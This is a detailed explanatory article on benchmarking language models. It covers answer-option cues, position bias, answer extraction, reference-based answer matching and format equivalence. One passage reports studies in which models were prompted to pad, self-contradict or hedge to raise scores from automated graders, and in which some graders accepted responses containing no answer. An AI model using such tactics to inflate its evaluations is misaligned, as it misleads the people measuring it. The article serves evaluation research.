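A system that can produce the right answer to a share A_FT of the questions, and guesses blindly on the others, would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k in multiple choice. E is the amount by which its actual score exceeds that. Suppose a system gets 80% with four options and 55% without them. Then

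E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.1375.

The two scores are 25 points apart. Blind guessing explains 11.25 of those points, and the other 13.75 are the exploitation.

The name is a little harsh, because E includes everything except blind guessing, including elimination based on real knowledge, the benefit of a clearer question, and mistakes in scoring the free-text answers. Raman and colleagues scored those answers with fixed rules for numbers and formulas. If such rules had wrongly rejected 5 points' worth of answers in the example, the true A_FT would be 0.60 and E would fall to 0.10. E also has a lower ceiling for stronger systems. OpenAI's o3 got 77.34% in free text, so with four options its E could not exceed 0.17 even if its multiple-choice score were perfect.

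Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Nearly every model kept an advantage after the researchers allowed for guessing. Working out a slightly wrong answer and then picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made, which is a problem for testers who write each distractor to represent a particular misunderstanding.

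Answer options can help a model more when it sees them before reasoning than when it sees them afterwards. A model that reasons with the options can test each one, compare them, and abandon a calculation whose result is not listed. If it has already finished reasoning, it can only match the options to the answer it has. Raman and colleagues had models work out an answer from the question alone, then showed them the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. They counted an item as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right, and they corrected for what each model could get from the options alone. All but one of the models still did better when they saw the options before reasoning. The researchers conclude that multiple choice is a good proxy for free-text performance as long as the model reasons only before it sees the options.

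### Option order and letters

Studies up to 2024, many of them on models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, found that reordering the options could change a model's answers and its place in a ranking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer models by placing the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied across the four positions by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the range to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, but left GPT-5.2 at 3.6. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode.

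The effect persists in some models and settings. Adding five solved examples to the prompt increased Qwen3-1.7B's range to 56.9 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese varied by 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues used 1,425 questions for each language other than English, so a difference of a point or two might be chance, but 20 points is far too large to be chance.

Most benchmarks spread the correct answers fairly evenly over the letters. A preference for A therefore gains points on some items and loses them on others, and the average can look healthy while many individual answers depend on the order. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found a neat way to separate these effects. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. A system that always chooses the same option then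 uses all the letters equally often, and any imbalance must come from questions on which its choice changes. This gives an exact identity:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions. Suppose a system's choice changes on 20% of four-option questions, and on those it answers A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. Over the whole test, it answers A 28% of the time and each other letter 24%. A second system might flip on 40% of the questions but answer A on only 32.5% of those. Its overall letter shares would be identical, although the order affects twice as many questions, so counting letters is a poor way to measure how much the order matters.

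In data from 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Within a benchmark, flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities.

### Finding the chosen letter

When a system writes a paragraph before it answers, software has to find the chosen letter in the text, usually by searching for a pattern such as "Answer: C". *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that ends "The most probable answer may be C." A person reads this as C, but the paper's pattern search found no answer, and reading the choice from the model's letter probabilities gave A.

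One study compared human readers with several methods of extracting the chosen option from a model's response, using responses from eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pattern matching scored 97.9 when the prompt prescribed the form of the answer, but 84.3 when the prompt allowed the model to reason first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to extract answers scored higher under both prompts, at 98.4 and 89.7. People agreed with one another almost perfectly under both. Some responses are ambiguous even to a human reader, such as one that names the letter C but gives the text of option B.

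Extraction errors can hide real effects. On a corrected version of MMLU, the eight models averaged 57.7% with a prescribed format and 57.6% with free reasoning when pattern matching extracted their answers. With the trained extractor, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. Pattern matching missed the gain because it found no letter in about 8% of the free-reasoning answers.

Larger models have the same problem. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues told 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and then the answer. On multiple-choice questions, pattern-based scoring understated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and lowered its rank by about 18 places. Gemma-3 4B rose six places although its score hardly changed. Qwen3-32B had followed the format, and parsing failures accounted for only 0.5 of its lost points. Nearly all the rest came from comparing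 the extracted text with the answer key, which fails if, for instance, the model writes out the option after its letter. The reference judgments came from another language model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. In a smaller check on MMLU, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, gives Llama-3.3-70B 84% by pattern matching and 89% by human reading.

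Typical errors are much smaller than these. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved an affected model's score by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Switching between letter probabilities and written answers had a median effect of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. One benchmark was set to stop generating text at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before it had finished reasoning, so its answers were empty, and fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points.

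A tester can catch the worst failures by reporting how many responses had no readable answer, since the final score may hide them. For example, the procedure in *ABCD* (2026), a paper on biases in multiple-choice evaluation, tries four patterns in turn and picks a random answer if they all fail, so an unreadable response to a ten-option question still earns a tenth of a point on average. All of these rules are objective in the narrow sense, but their mistakes depend on how a system phrases its answers, so they penalise some systems more than others.

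### When listing the options lowers the score

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring 22 models on multiple-choice questions. In the usual format, the prompt lists lettered options and the model answers with a letter. In the other, the prompt omits the options. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer.

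On MMLU, average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with continuations. The result was reversed on HellaSwag, with 34.4% for letters and 70.8% for continuations. Accuracy was also higher with continuations on PIQA and WinoGrande, two other commonsense tests that involve completing a text, by 18 and 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that training to predict text prepares a model better for continuing a story than for choosing a letter. Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

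A score of 34.4% on HellaSwag clearly understates what these models can do, but it is less clear whether 70.8% is the right figure. Chandak and colleagues cite a study in which models reached up to 70% on HellaSwag without seeing the passage they were supposed to continue. If the wrong endings read less naturally than the right one, scoring by probability will favour the right ending whether or not the model has understood the passage.

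### Testing the remedies

Increasing the number of options from four to ten cuts the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 10%, but it does less to stop models from exploiting cues in the options. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. Raman and colleagues found that, when shown only the options, nearly all the non-reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro's less successfully than MMLU's. Most still got 5% to 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Reasoning models found MMLU-Pro's options easier to exploit than non-reasoning models found MMLU's. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained also exploited MMLU-Pro more successfully than MMLU. These results are compatible if the added wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead a model that has only a prompt, but share features that a classifier can learn. Harder options may therefore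 reduce exploitation today but leave more cues for later systems to find.

"None of the above" is meant to stop a system from finding the answer by elimination. In four-option questions, Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with it a quarter of the time and a random wrong answer the rest of the time. When models saw the options without the question, they then scored closer to chance, and reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice when they were given the question but saw the options only after a first round of reasoning.

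That loss reflects more than exploitation, because rejecting every listed answer takes more confidence than finding the best one. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" in only 58% of the cases where it was correct, though it rarely chose it wrongly. The option also lets a system get full credit by luck if it works out a wrong number, finds it missing from the list and picks "none of the above" when the tester has removed the right answer. An "I don't know" option makes less difference. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger added one to their choices-only test on ARC, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy with reasoning fell from 52.9% to 48.5%, still far above chance.

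Shuffling the options once balances the letters, but each answer may still depend on the order the system saw. Ok and colleagues tested two stronger corrections on questions with at least three options. Without any correction, moving all the correct answers to a single letter could change accuracy by 16.7 points on average, and 15.4% of model pairs changed places between orderings. Estimating a model's preference for each letter and dividing it out reduced this change in accuracy to 9.6 points, but just as many pairs changed places. Asking each question in its given order and in reverse, then multiplying the two probabilities for each option, reduced the change to 8.2 points and the share of pairs that changed places to 10.6%. Using both corrections reduced the change in accuracy to about 5 points.

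The reversal method increased accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also increased the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points. Some of the gain in stability therefore came from models giving the same wrong answer each time. Both corrections require the model's probabilities for the answer letters, which a tester often can't get. Reordering also doesn't change the content of the options, so a correct answer that stands out will do so in any position.

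Having a model reason before it sees the options is the most direct remedy for working backward from them, but reasoning models can't really follow this procedure because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options. Of the reasoning models they tested, Raman and colleagues could switch this off only in the Qwen3 models. Models can also answer correctly and then choose the wrong letter, which happened with under 1% of correct free answers for one model and 67.5% for another. The questions must also make sense without their options, which rules out "Which of the following...?" The researchers' filters left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. For questions that pass, a tester could drop the options and compare the free answer with a reference answer.

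### Repairs from educational testing

Balepur and colleagues, in their critique of multiple-choice evaluation, argue that many of these faults come from careless item writing and that educators worked out how to fix them long ago. One published rule for item writers is to keep the options similar in content. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead. This is only one item, but it shows how a reasoning trace can help an item writer find a specific fault.

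Another recommendation is to produce all the options in the same way. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, which gives a classifier an obvious difference to learn. But having the same writer produce every option may not be enough. Chandak and colleagues also tested a replica of MMLU for which a language model had written the questions and all the options, and their classifier scored 61% on it, far more than on the original. A right answer taken from a source document may still differ from wrong answers that the same writer invented.

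Exams can also discourage guessing with negative marking, which subtracts points for wrong answers and lets the respondent skip questions. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess is worth 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average. But a system that has eliminated two options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing. If the systems answer every question, the penalty only rescales their accuracy and leaves the ranking unchanged. Elimination scoring, in which the respondent crosses out the options it is sure are wrong, gives credit for partial knowledge directly. In probability scoring, the respondent states its confidence in each option, which rewards systems that know when they might be wrong.

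Balepur and colleagues also suggest using item response theory to find bad items. It works for items with wrong answer keys, but is less suited to detecting cues in the options. If stronger systems are better at exploiting those cues, they will get the item right more often, and the fitted model will give it a high discrimination, as it would a good item.

Contrast sets, which pair two questions that have the same options but different answers, address the cues more directly. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks which of the two increases moisture. A system that uses only the options will give the same answer to both questions, so it will get one right and one wrong, and score zero if credit requires both to be right. In 2024, Balepur and Rudinger used pairs like this to test models on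 commonsense questions and found no model that ranked high because of cues in the options.

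## Open-ended short answers checked against a reference answer

Removing the options from a question removes all the cues they carry, and the tester can still score each answer 0 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The system usually reasons before it answers, so the tester first has to find the final answer in the response and then compare it with the reference, which is the difficult step.

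### Comparing strings, formulas and meanings

The simplest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches the reference letter by letter. It rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers judged correct and accepted none of the 26 judged wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

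For mathematics, a symbolic checker can parse both answers and test whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. But whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, point out that 1 + 3.14 is wrong as an exact value of 1 + π but may be fine in an applied problem. "6.79" can also match "6.79 Nm" if the question specifies the unit.

A language model can take such context into account. Zhao and colleagues compared grading methods on four sets of answers already labeled right or wrong. On average, exact match agreed with the labels 57% of the time and the symbolic checker Math-Verify 66%, while the model-based methods ranged from 84% to 93%. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic target, because 53 of the 80 remaining disagreements they examined by hand involved faulty labels or ambiguous cases.

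Testers often combine the methods. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) tries exact match first and sends only the misses to a language model. This saves money and fits the figures from Feng and colleagues, since exact match is nearly always right when it accepts an answer but often wrong when it rejects one.

### Matching is usually easier than judging

A model can also grade an answer without a reference, but it then has to work out whether the answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues reproduce an MMLU-Pro question that asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K, with correct arithmetic. A grader with the reference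 can reject this answer by comparing 2.89 with 0, whereas a grader without it has to recognize that "total" includes the surroundings, which Gemma left out.

Some answers are easier to check directly than to match against a reference answer. Suppose a system must draw a graph (a network of points and lines) in which the shortest path between two given points has four steps. A short program can find the shortest path in any proposed graph and count its steps. To match the proposed graph against a reference graph, the grader must work out whether the two have the same structure under different labels, which is generally much harder. Even a perfect comparison would reject most correct answers, because many different graphs meet the requirement.

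### Measuring agreement with Scott's π

Chandak and colleagues tested answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and Math-Verify supplied the true result for each free answer. A plain percentage of agreement would have been misleading here, since a grader that marks everything right agrees with the truth 70% of the time if the system is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

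| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Grader marks wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The grader and the truth agree on 60 + 20 answers, so the observed agreement Pₒ is 0.80. Scott's π averages the two shares of right answers, 0.75 and 0.65, to get 0.70. Two raters who each marked 70% of answers right at random would agree with probability

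Pₑ = 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58,

and so

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52.

A grader that marked all 100 answers right would have 65% agreement but a π of −0.21. Cohen's kappa, the more common measure, calculates chance agreement using the share of answers each rater marks right. Chandak and colleagues avoided kappa because, for the same observed agreement, it increases as the share of answers the grader marks right moves away from the true share.

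| Scoring method on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| Grading by DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Asking the system about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the most probable option as a continuation | 0.07 |

A very small model with the reference graded far more accurately than a model about 400 times its size without it. The option-by-option method requires the system to accept the right option and reject all the others. It put the system's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but often gave credit on different questions, which is why agreement on individual answers matters.

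The figure of 0.26 for multiple choice needs careful interpretation because the matcher graded the same responses as Math-Verify, whereas the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt at a different task. Some of the disagreement would appear even if the system answered the free-form question twice. But chance variation between attempts should produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the multiple-choice errors the system received credit when its free-form answer was wrong.

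### Agreement with human graders

Since Math-Verify can score MATH, answer matching is more useful for answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues gave 200 MMLU-Pro questions to each of four models, for 800 responses, and had all four answer the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, for another 792. Two of the researchers independently rated, from 1 to 5, whether each response matched the reference. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question with its four responses.

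On the questions that passed both checks, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 models came close. Models that graded without the reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Like the matchers, the two humans graded by comparing responses with the reference, because they weren't experts in every subject. Their agreement with the matchers is therefore evidence that the matchers made these comparisons accurately, but not that the references were correct.

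Matching added little to the cost. Across 17 models, answering and matching together cost no more than multiple choice, and cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. The models wrote longer responses when they saw options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't listed, they tried again or checked the options one by one. The saving depends on this written reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to a test that takes the answer directly from the model's probabilities for the option letters.

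### Questions that depend on their options

Many multiple-choice questions can't be answered properly without their options, even when the question never mentions them, because the options show how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 rate whether each MMLU-Pro question could be answered without its options, which reduced about 12,000 questions to 5,500. They took their 800 questions from these, balanced by subject, and 493 remained after the human checks. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of 198 questions remained.

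The filtering also changed the mix of subjects. It kept most questions with numerical answers but considerably reduced the number in law, psychology and history, so a system's score on the converted MMLU-Pro mostly reflects science, mathematics and engineering. The converted and original scores therefore differ in subject as well as format, and a fair comparison would use the same questions in both formats.

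Writing new questions for the format avoids this loss. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. Both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would correctly answer "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", so a writer had to ask for the city or the company. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where the two answers agreed.

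The researchers then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automated grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, but 15 were actually right. Most of the other 41 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers, and the researchers estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. They selected questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered wrongly, so the set is harder for those models than a random sample of similar questions would be.

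### Hedged and multiple answers

An automated grader marks each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is an answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, so a system can't earn credit by listing several candidates. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two.

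The third grade, for questions not attempted, allows the negative marking used in some exams. If a correct answer earns 1 point, no attempt earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p). With p = 9, that threshold is 90%. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o has the higher accuracy, but with p = 1 it scores −22.6 points per hundred questions and Claude scores −7.2.

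These results depend on small decisions in the grader's instructions. The SimpleQA prompt reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) accepts "124k" when the reference is 120k. Chandak and colleagues allowed a numerical error of less than 1%. The shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts an incomplete answer as incorrect, although the original definition counts it as not attempted unless it contradicts the reference. This difference changes any score that penalises errors but doesn't affect plain accuracy.

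*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could raise their scores by changing how they presented their answers. Two models were instructed to pad their answers, to give the correct answer first and contradict it later, or to give vague answers with several possibilities when unsure. Four models, overlapping with the first two, then graded the responses against the reference answers. The tactics mostly lowered the scores. With right-or-wrong grading on GPQA Diamond, vague answers turned a 0 into a 1 on at most 9.4% of the questions in any comparison, and they usually lost more credit on other questions than they gained.

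Partial credit was easier to exploit. When the matchers could give any score from 0 to 1, vague answers from Qwen2.5-7B raised its average score slightly in seven of eight comparisons on GPQA Diamond. The small Gemma-2-2B matcher gave far higher scores than the others and accepted every answer in some sets.

The tactics were fixed prompts, so these results provide little evidence about how a system trained on the matcher's verdicts would behave. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some graders often accepted responses that contained no answer, even when given the reference answer. A tester can check for this weakness by including a few empty or deliberately evasive responses among those to be graded.

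### Wrong and incomplete references

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. Its creators wanted every question to have an unambiguous, easily verifiable solution. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, they use OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each answer and compare it with the reference. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the main score is accuracy, with no credit for "I don't know", so a system maximizes its expected score by always guessing. The benchmark separately reports how well a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

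Such difficult questions are also difficult to check. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review all 2,500 items with help from language models. They confirmed 668 as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. Where the reference answer was faulty, it was usually just wrong. One item asked how often a language model should accept words proposed by a second, identical model under a standard method for speeding up text generation. The published answer was a rate below 1, because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

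GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text-only items with a revised question or reference, and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only set, which implies that these revisions affected about a quarter of the items. The true effect may be smaller, because the reviewers looked for suspicious items where models disagreed with the reference and so were less likely to catch a wrong reference that the models happened to match. The seven models in the main comparison all gained 7 to 12 points and none overtook another, so the faults lowered their scores but barely affected the comparison between them.

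When a program calculates the reference answers, one mistake in it can affect many of them. In a tax benchmark examined in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), the program omitted a rule that one line of the form can't go below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete, so a mismatch is much weaker evidence than a match. Feng and colleagues rechecked answers from an older question-answering dataset and estimated that about 30% of those marked incorrect were factually right, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. They also had models grade 624 answers against the references as right or wrong. The models accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

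Feng and colleagues used this asymmetry to design a grader that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the rest against Wikipedia passages retrieved using only the question. On 384 new answers, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points, compared with 0.20 under right-or-wrong matching, but wrong answers gained 0.07 points instead of 0.03. A complete list of acceptable answers, where possible, may avoid this trade-off. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model given the full set of correct answers agreed with a human on 99.3% of responses to questions with several answers and 98.0% of responses to questions with one.

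Matchers don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade by the new reference. On a set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The failing models often rejected answers that matched the new reference, but the problem nearly disappeared when the replacement was an answer the grader already treated as correct.

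Random replacements are an extreme test because many were absurd, and plausible ones usually did less damage. But a matcher that relies on what it learned in training may not apply a correct reference that contradicts it. It may also accept a right answer when the reference is wrong, so two matchers can give different scores because they learned different things. Testers can measure this reliance directly by swapping some references before they choose a matcher.

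### Which answers graders get wrong

Average agreement can hide a group of answers that nearly every grader gets wrong. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used item response theory to find them. They had 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters grade school students' and tutoring students' science answers against references, using five labels such as "correct", "contradictory" and "partially correct". They extended the Rasch model, with graders in place of test-takers and student answers as items:

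P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b + u)).

Here P is the probability that the grader chooses the same label as the experts, θ is the grader's ability and b is the difficulty of grading the answer. The term u allows a grader to be better or worse on all the answers to a particular question. Without it, such differences would violate local independence. When the researchers fitted the model to separate halves of the data, the ability estimates correlated above 0.99 and the difficulty estimates at about 0.79. The difficulty estimates are less certain because each is based on only 17 grades, or about half that in the split test.

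On the hardest fifth of the answers in one dataset, Gemma-3-12B chose the experts' label 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. These figures are low partly because Cong and colleagues used the same grades to identify the hardest answers. But picking one of the five labels at random would match the experts 20% of the time, so the models often chose the same wrong label, or the experts' label was doubtful. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which, as with the faulty keys that Land and Bikel found.

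The hard answers tended to be further in meaning from the reference and less like other students' answers, though both links were modest. Length had almost no relation to difficulty. As answers got harder, the models increasingly labelled them "partially correct", whatever label the experts had chosen. Yet they often marked partially correct answers as fully correct. A right-or-wrong scale removes the middle label, but the grader must then decide whether an incomplete answer counts as right or wrong.

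## Whether multiple choice and open-ended questions measure the same ability

Scores usually fall when a tester takes the options away. A lower average doesn't settle whether the two formats rank systems differently, let alone whether they measure different abilities. Suppose three systems answer the same questions with and without options, and consider two ways their scores might fall:

| System | With options | Without options, equal losses | Without options, unequal losses |
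|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 65% | 40% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The average score drops by 25 points whether the systems lose equally or unequally. If the losses are equal, the order and the margins stay the same, and either format can be used to pick the best system. If they are unequal, the system that did best on multiple choice comes last on open-ended questions. In both cases, A's multiple-choice score of 85% is a wrong estimate of how often it answers open-ended questions correctly.

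It is harder to establish whether the two formats measure the same ability than whether they rank systems in the same order. Two similar systems can swap places by chance, since on 200 questions the gap between two scores near 50% has a standard error of up to 5 points. Even if the ranking stays the same, the formats may measure different abilities, because systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Educational researchers therefore usually look at how strongly the two scores correlate across many people.

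### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Even two tests of exactly the same ability don't correlate perfectly, because each score contains some error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they increase the variance of each test but add nothing to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities, and dividing by that factor recovers the true correlation:

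r(true) = r(X, Y) / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90, an essay test has a reliability of 0.60, and their scores correlate at 0.70. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.70 / √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.95. The correction raises the estimated share of variation the tests have in common from 49% (0.70²) to about 91%.

The correction depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the essay test's reliability were 0.75 instead of 0.60, the corrected correlation would be only 0.85. A reliability estimate based only on rater agreement leaves out the luck of which essay questions came up, so it tends to be too high, which makes the correction too small. If both formats use the same questions, the corrected correlation comes out too high instead, because a student who happened to revise the right chapter gains on both.

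### Evidence from school tests

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, tested whether formats measure the same attribute, apart from differences in error and scale. They put two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items into three formats each: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they think are wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. For mathematical reasoning, they found no evidence against equivalence, though with 199 students they could have missed a small difference. For verbal comprehension, the written answers measured something different from both kinds of multiple choice.

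Rodriguez pooled correlations between multiple-choice and open-ended scores in a 2003 synthesis. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, report that the average correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same stem, the part of an item that asks the question. Tests with different stems differ in content as well as format, so a lower correlation between them is weak evidence of a format effect. But when the stems are identical, a test-taker who is lucky in which questions are asked benefits in both formats, which may account for part of the high correlation.

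Another approach is to ask how many underlying abilities are needed to explain the correlations between items. In *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990) did this for the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in computer science, which American high-school students take for college credit. They tested a model with a separate ability for each format, but a model with a single ability fitted best in each of two random halves of the sample. They suggested that the two kinds of question might draw on overlapping processes, or that a one-year course had given students little chance to get better at one than the other.

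Results from later studies vary more. In one study cited by Schult and Sparfeldt, a model with a separate ability for each format fitted the data better than a model with a single ability, and the two abilities correlated at 0.74 to 0.94. In another, they correlated at 0.94 or more. If both abilities follow bell curves, 11% of pairs of people would rank in opposite orders on the two abilities at a correlation of 0.94, and 23% would at 0.74.

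Even if written questions measure the same ability as multiple choice, they may measure it less efficiently. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, fitted item response models to the AP exams in chemistry and US history and found that the written part added little information to the multiple-choice part. Students could choose some of their written questions, and scoring students on which questions they chose gave almost as much information as scoring their answers. In a 1994 article, which Schult and Sparfeldt summarise, the same researchers calculated that essays would take about 20 times as much exam time as multiple choice to give the same amount of information about an average chemistry student.

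That ratio doesn't hold for all written questions. In a school science test that Schult and Sparfeldt also cite, multiple choice gave at most twice as much information per minute, and the written items gave more in one of six comparisons. These calculations also assume that both formats measure one ability, so they leave out anything extra that essays might measure, such as the ability to organise an argument.

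Schult and Sparfeldt compared the formats in two large international tests of fourth-graders, PIRLS in reading and TIMSS in mathematics. Multiple choice measured children near the average more precisely, while written answers were more precise for very weak and very strong children. In both subjects, scores on each format correlated at about 0.5 with the school grades of several thousand German children, and the correlations for the two formats differed by no more than 0.02. However, test developers often drop items during trials if they don't fit a single ability, so the two formats had less room to differ than they would in an unselected set of questions.

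### Levels and rankings of AI systems

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a check in which six models answered the same 150 questions, all from one day, once with five options and once with only the question. Scores changed with the format, but the researchers concluded that their findings about which model outperforms which held in both formats. They also concluded that multiple-choice accuracy should be read as an upper bound on performance in open-ended use.

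Chandak and colleagues found larger changes when they compared multiple choice with answer matching for 17 models. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions that people judged answerable without options, accuracy was more than 20 points lower across models with answer matching, and the best model got 60%. With so few questions, that score has a standard error of 4.4 points, so some models would change rank by chance. But some of the changes were statistically significant, and the rankings stayed much the same with a different matcher.

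Microsoft's WizardLM and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell considerably on GPQA Diamond, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro. Small proprietary models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the small models rose because their developers tune them for conversation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

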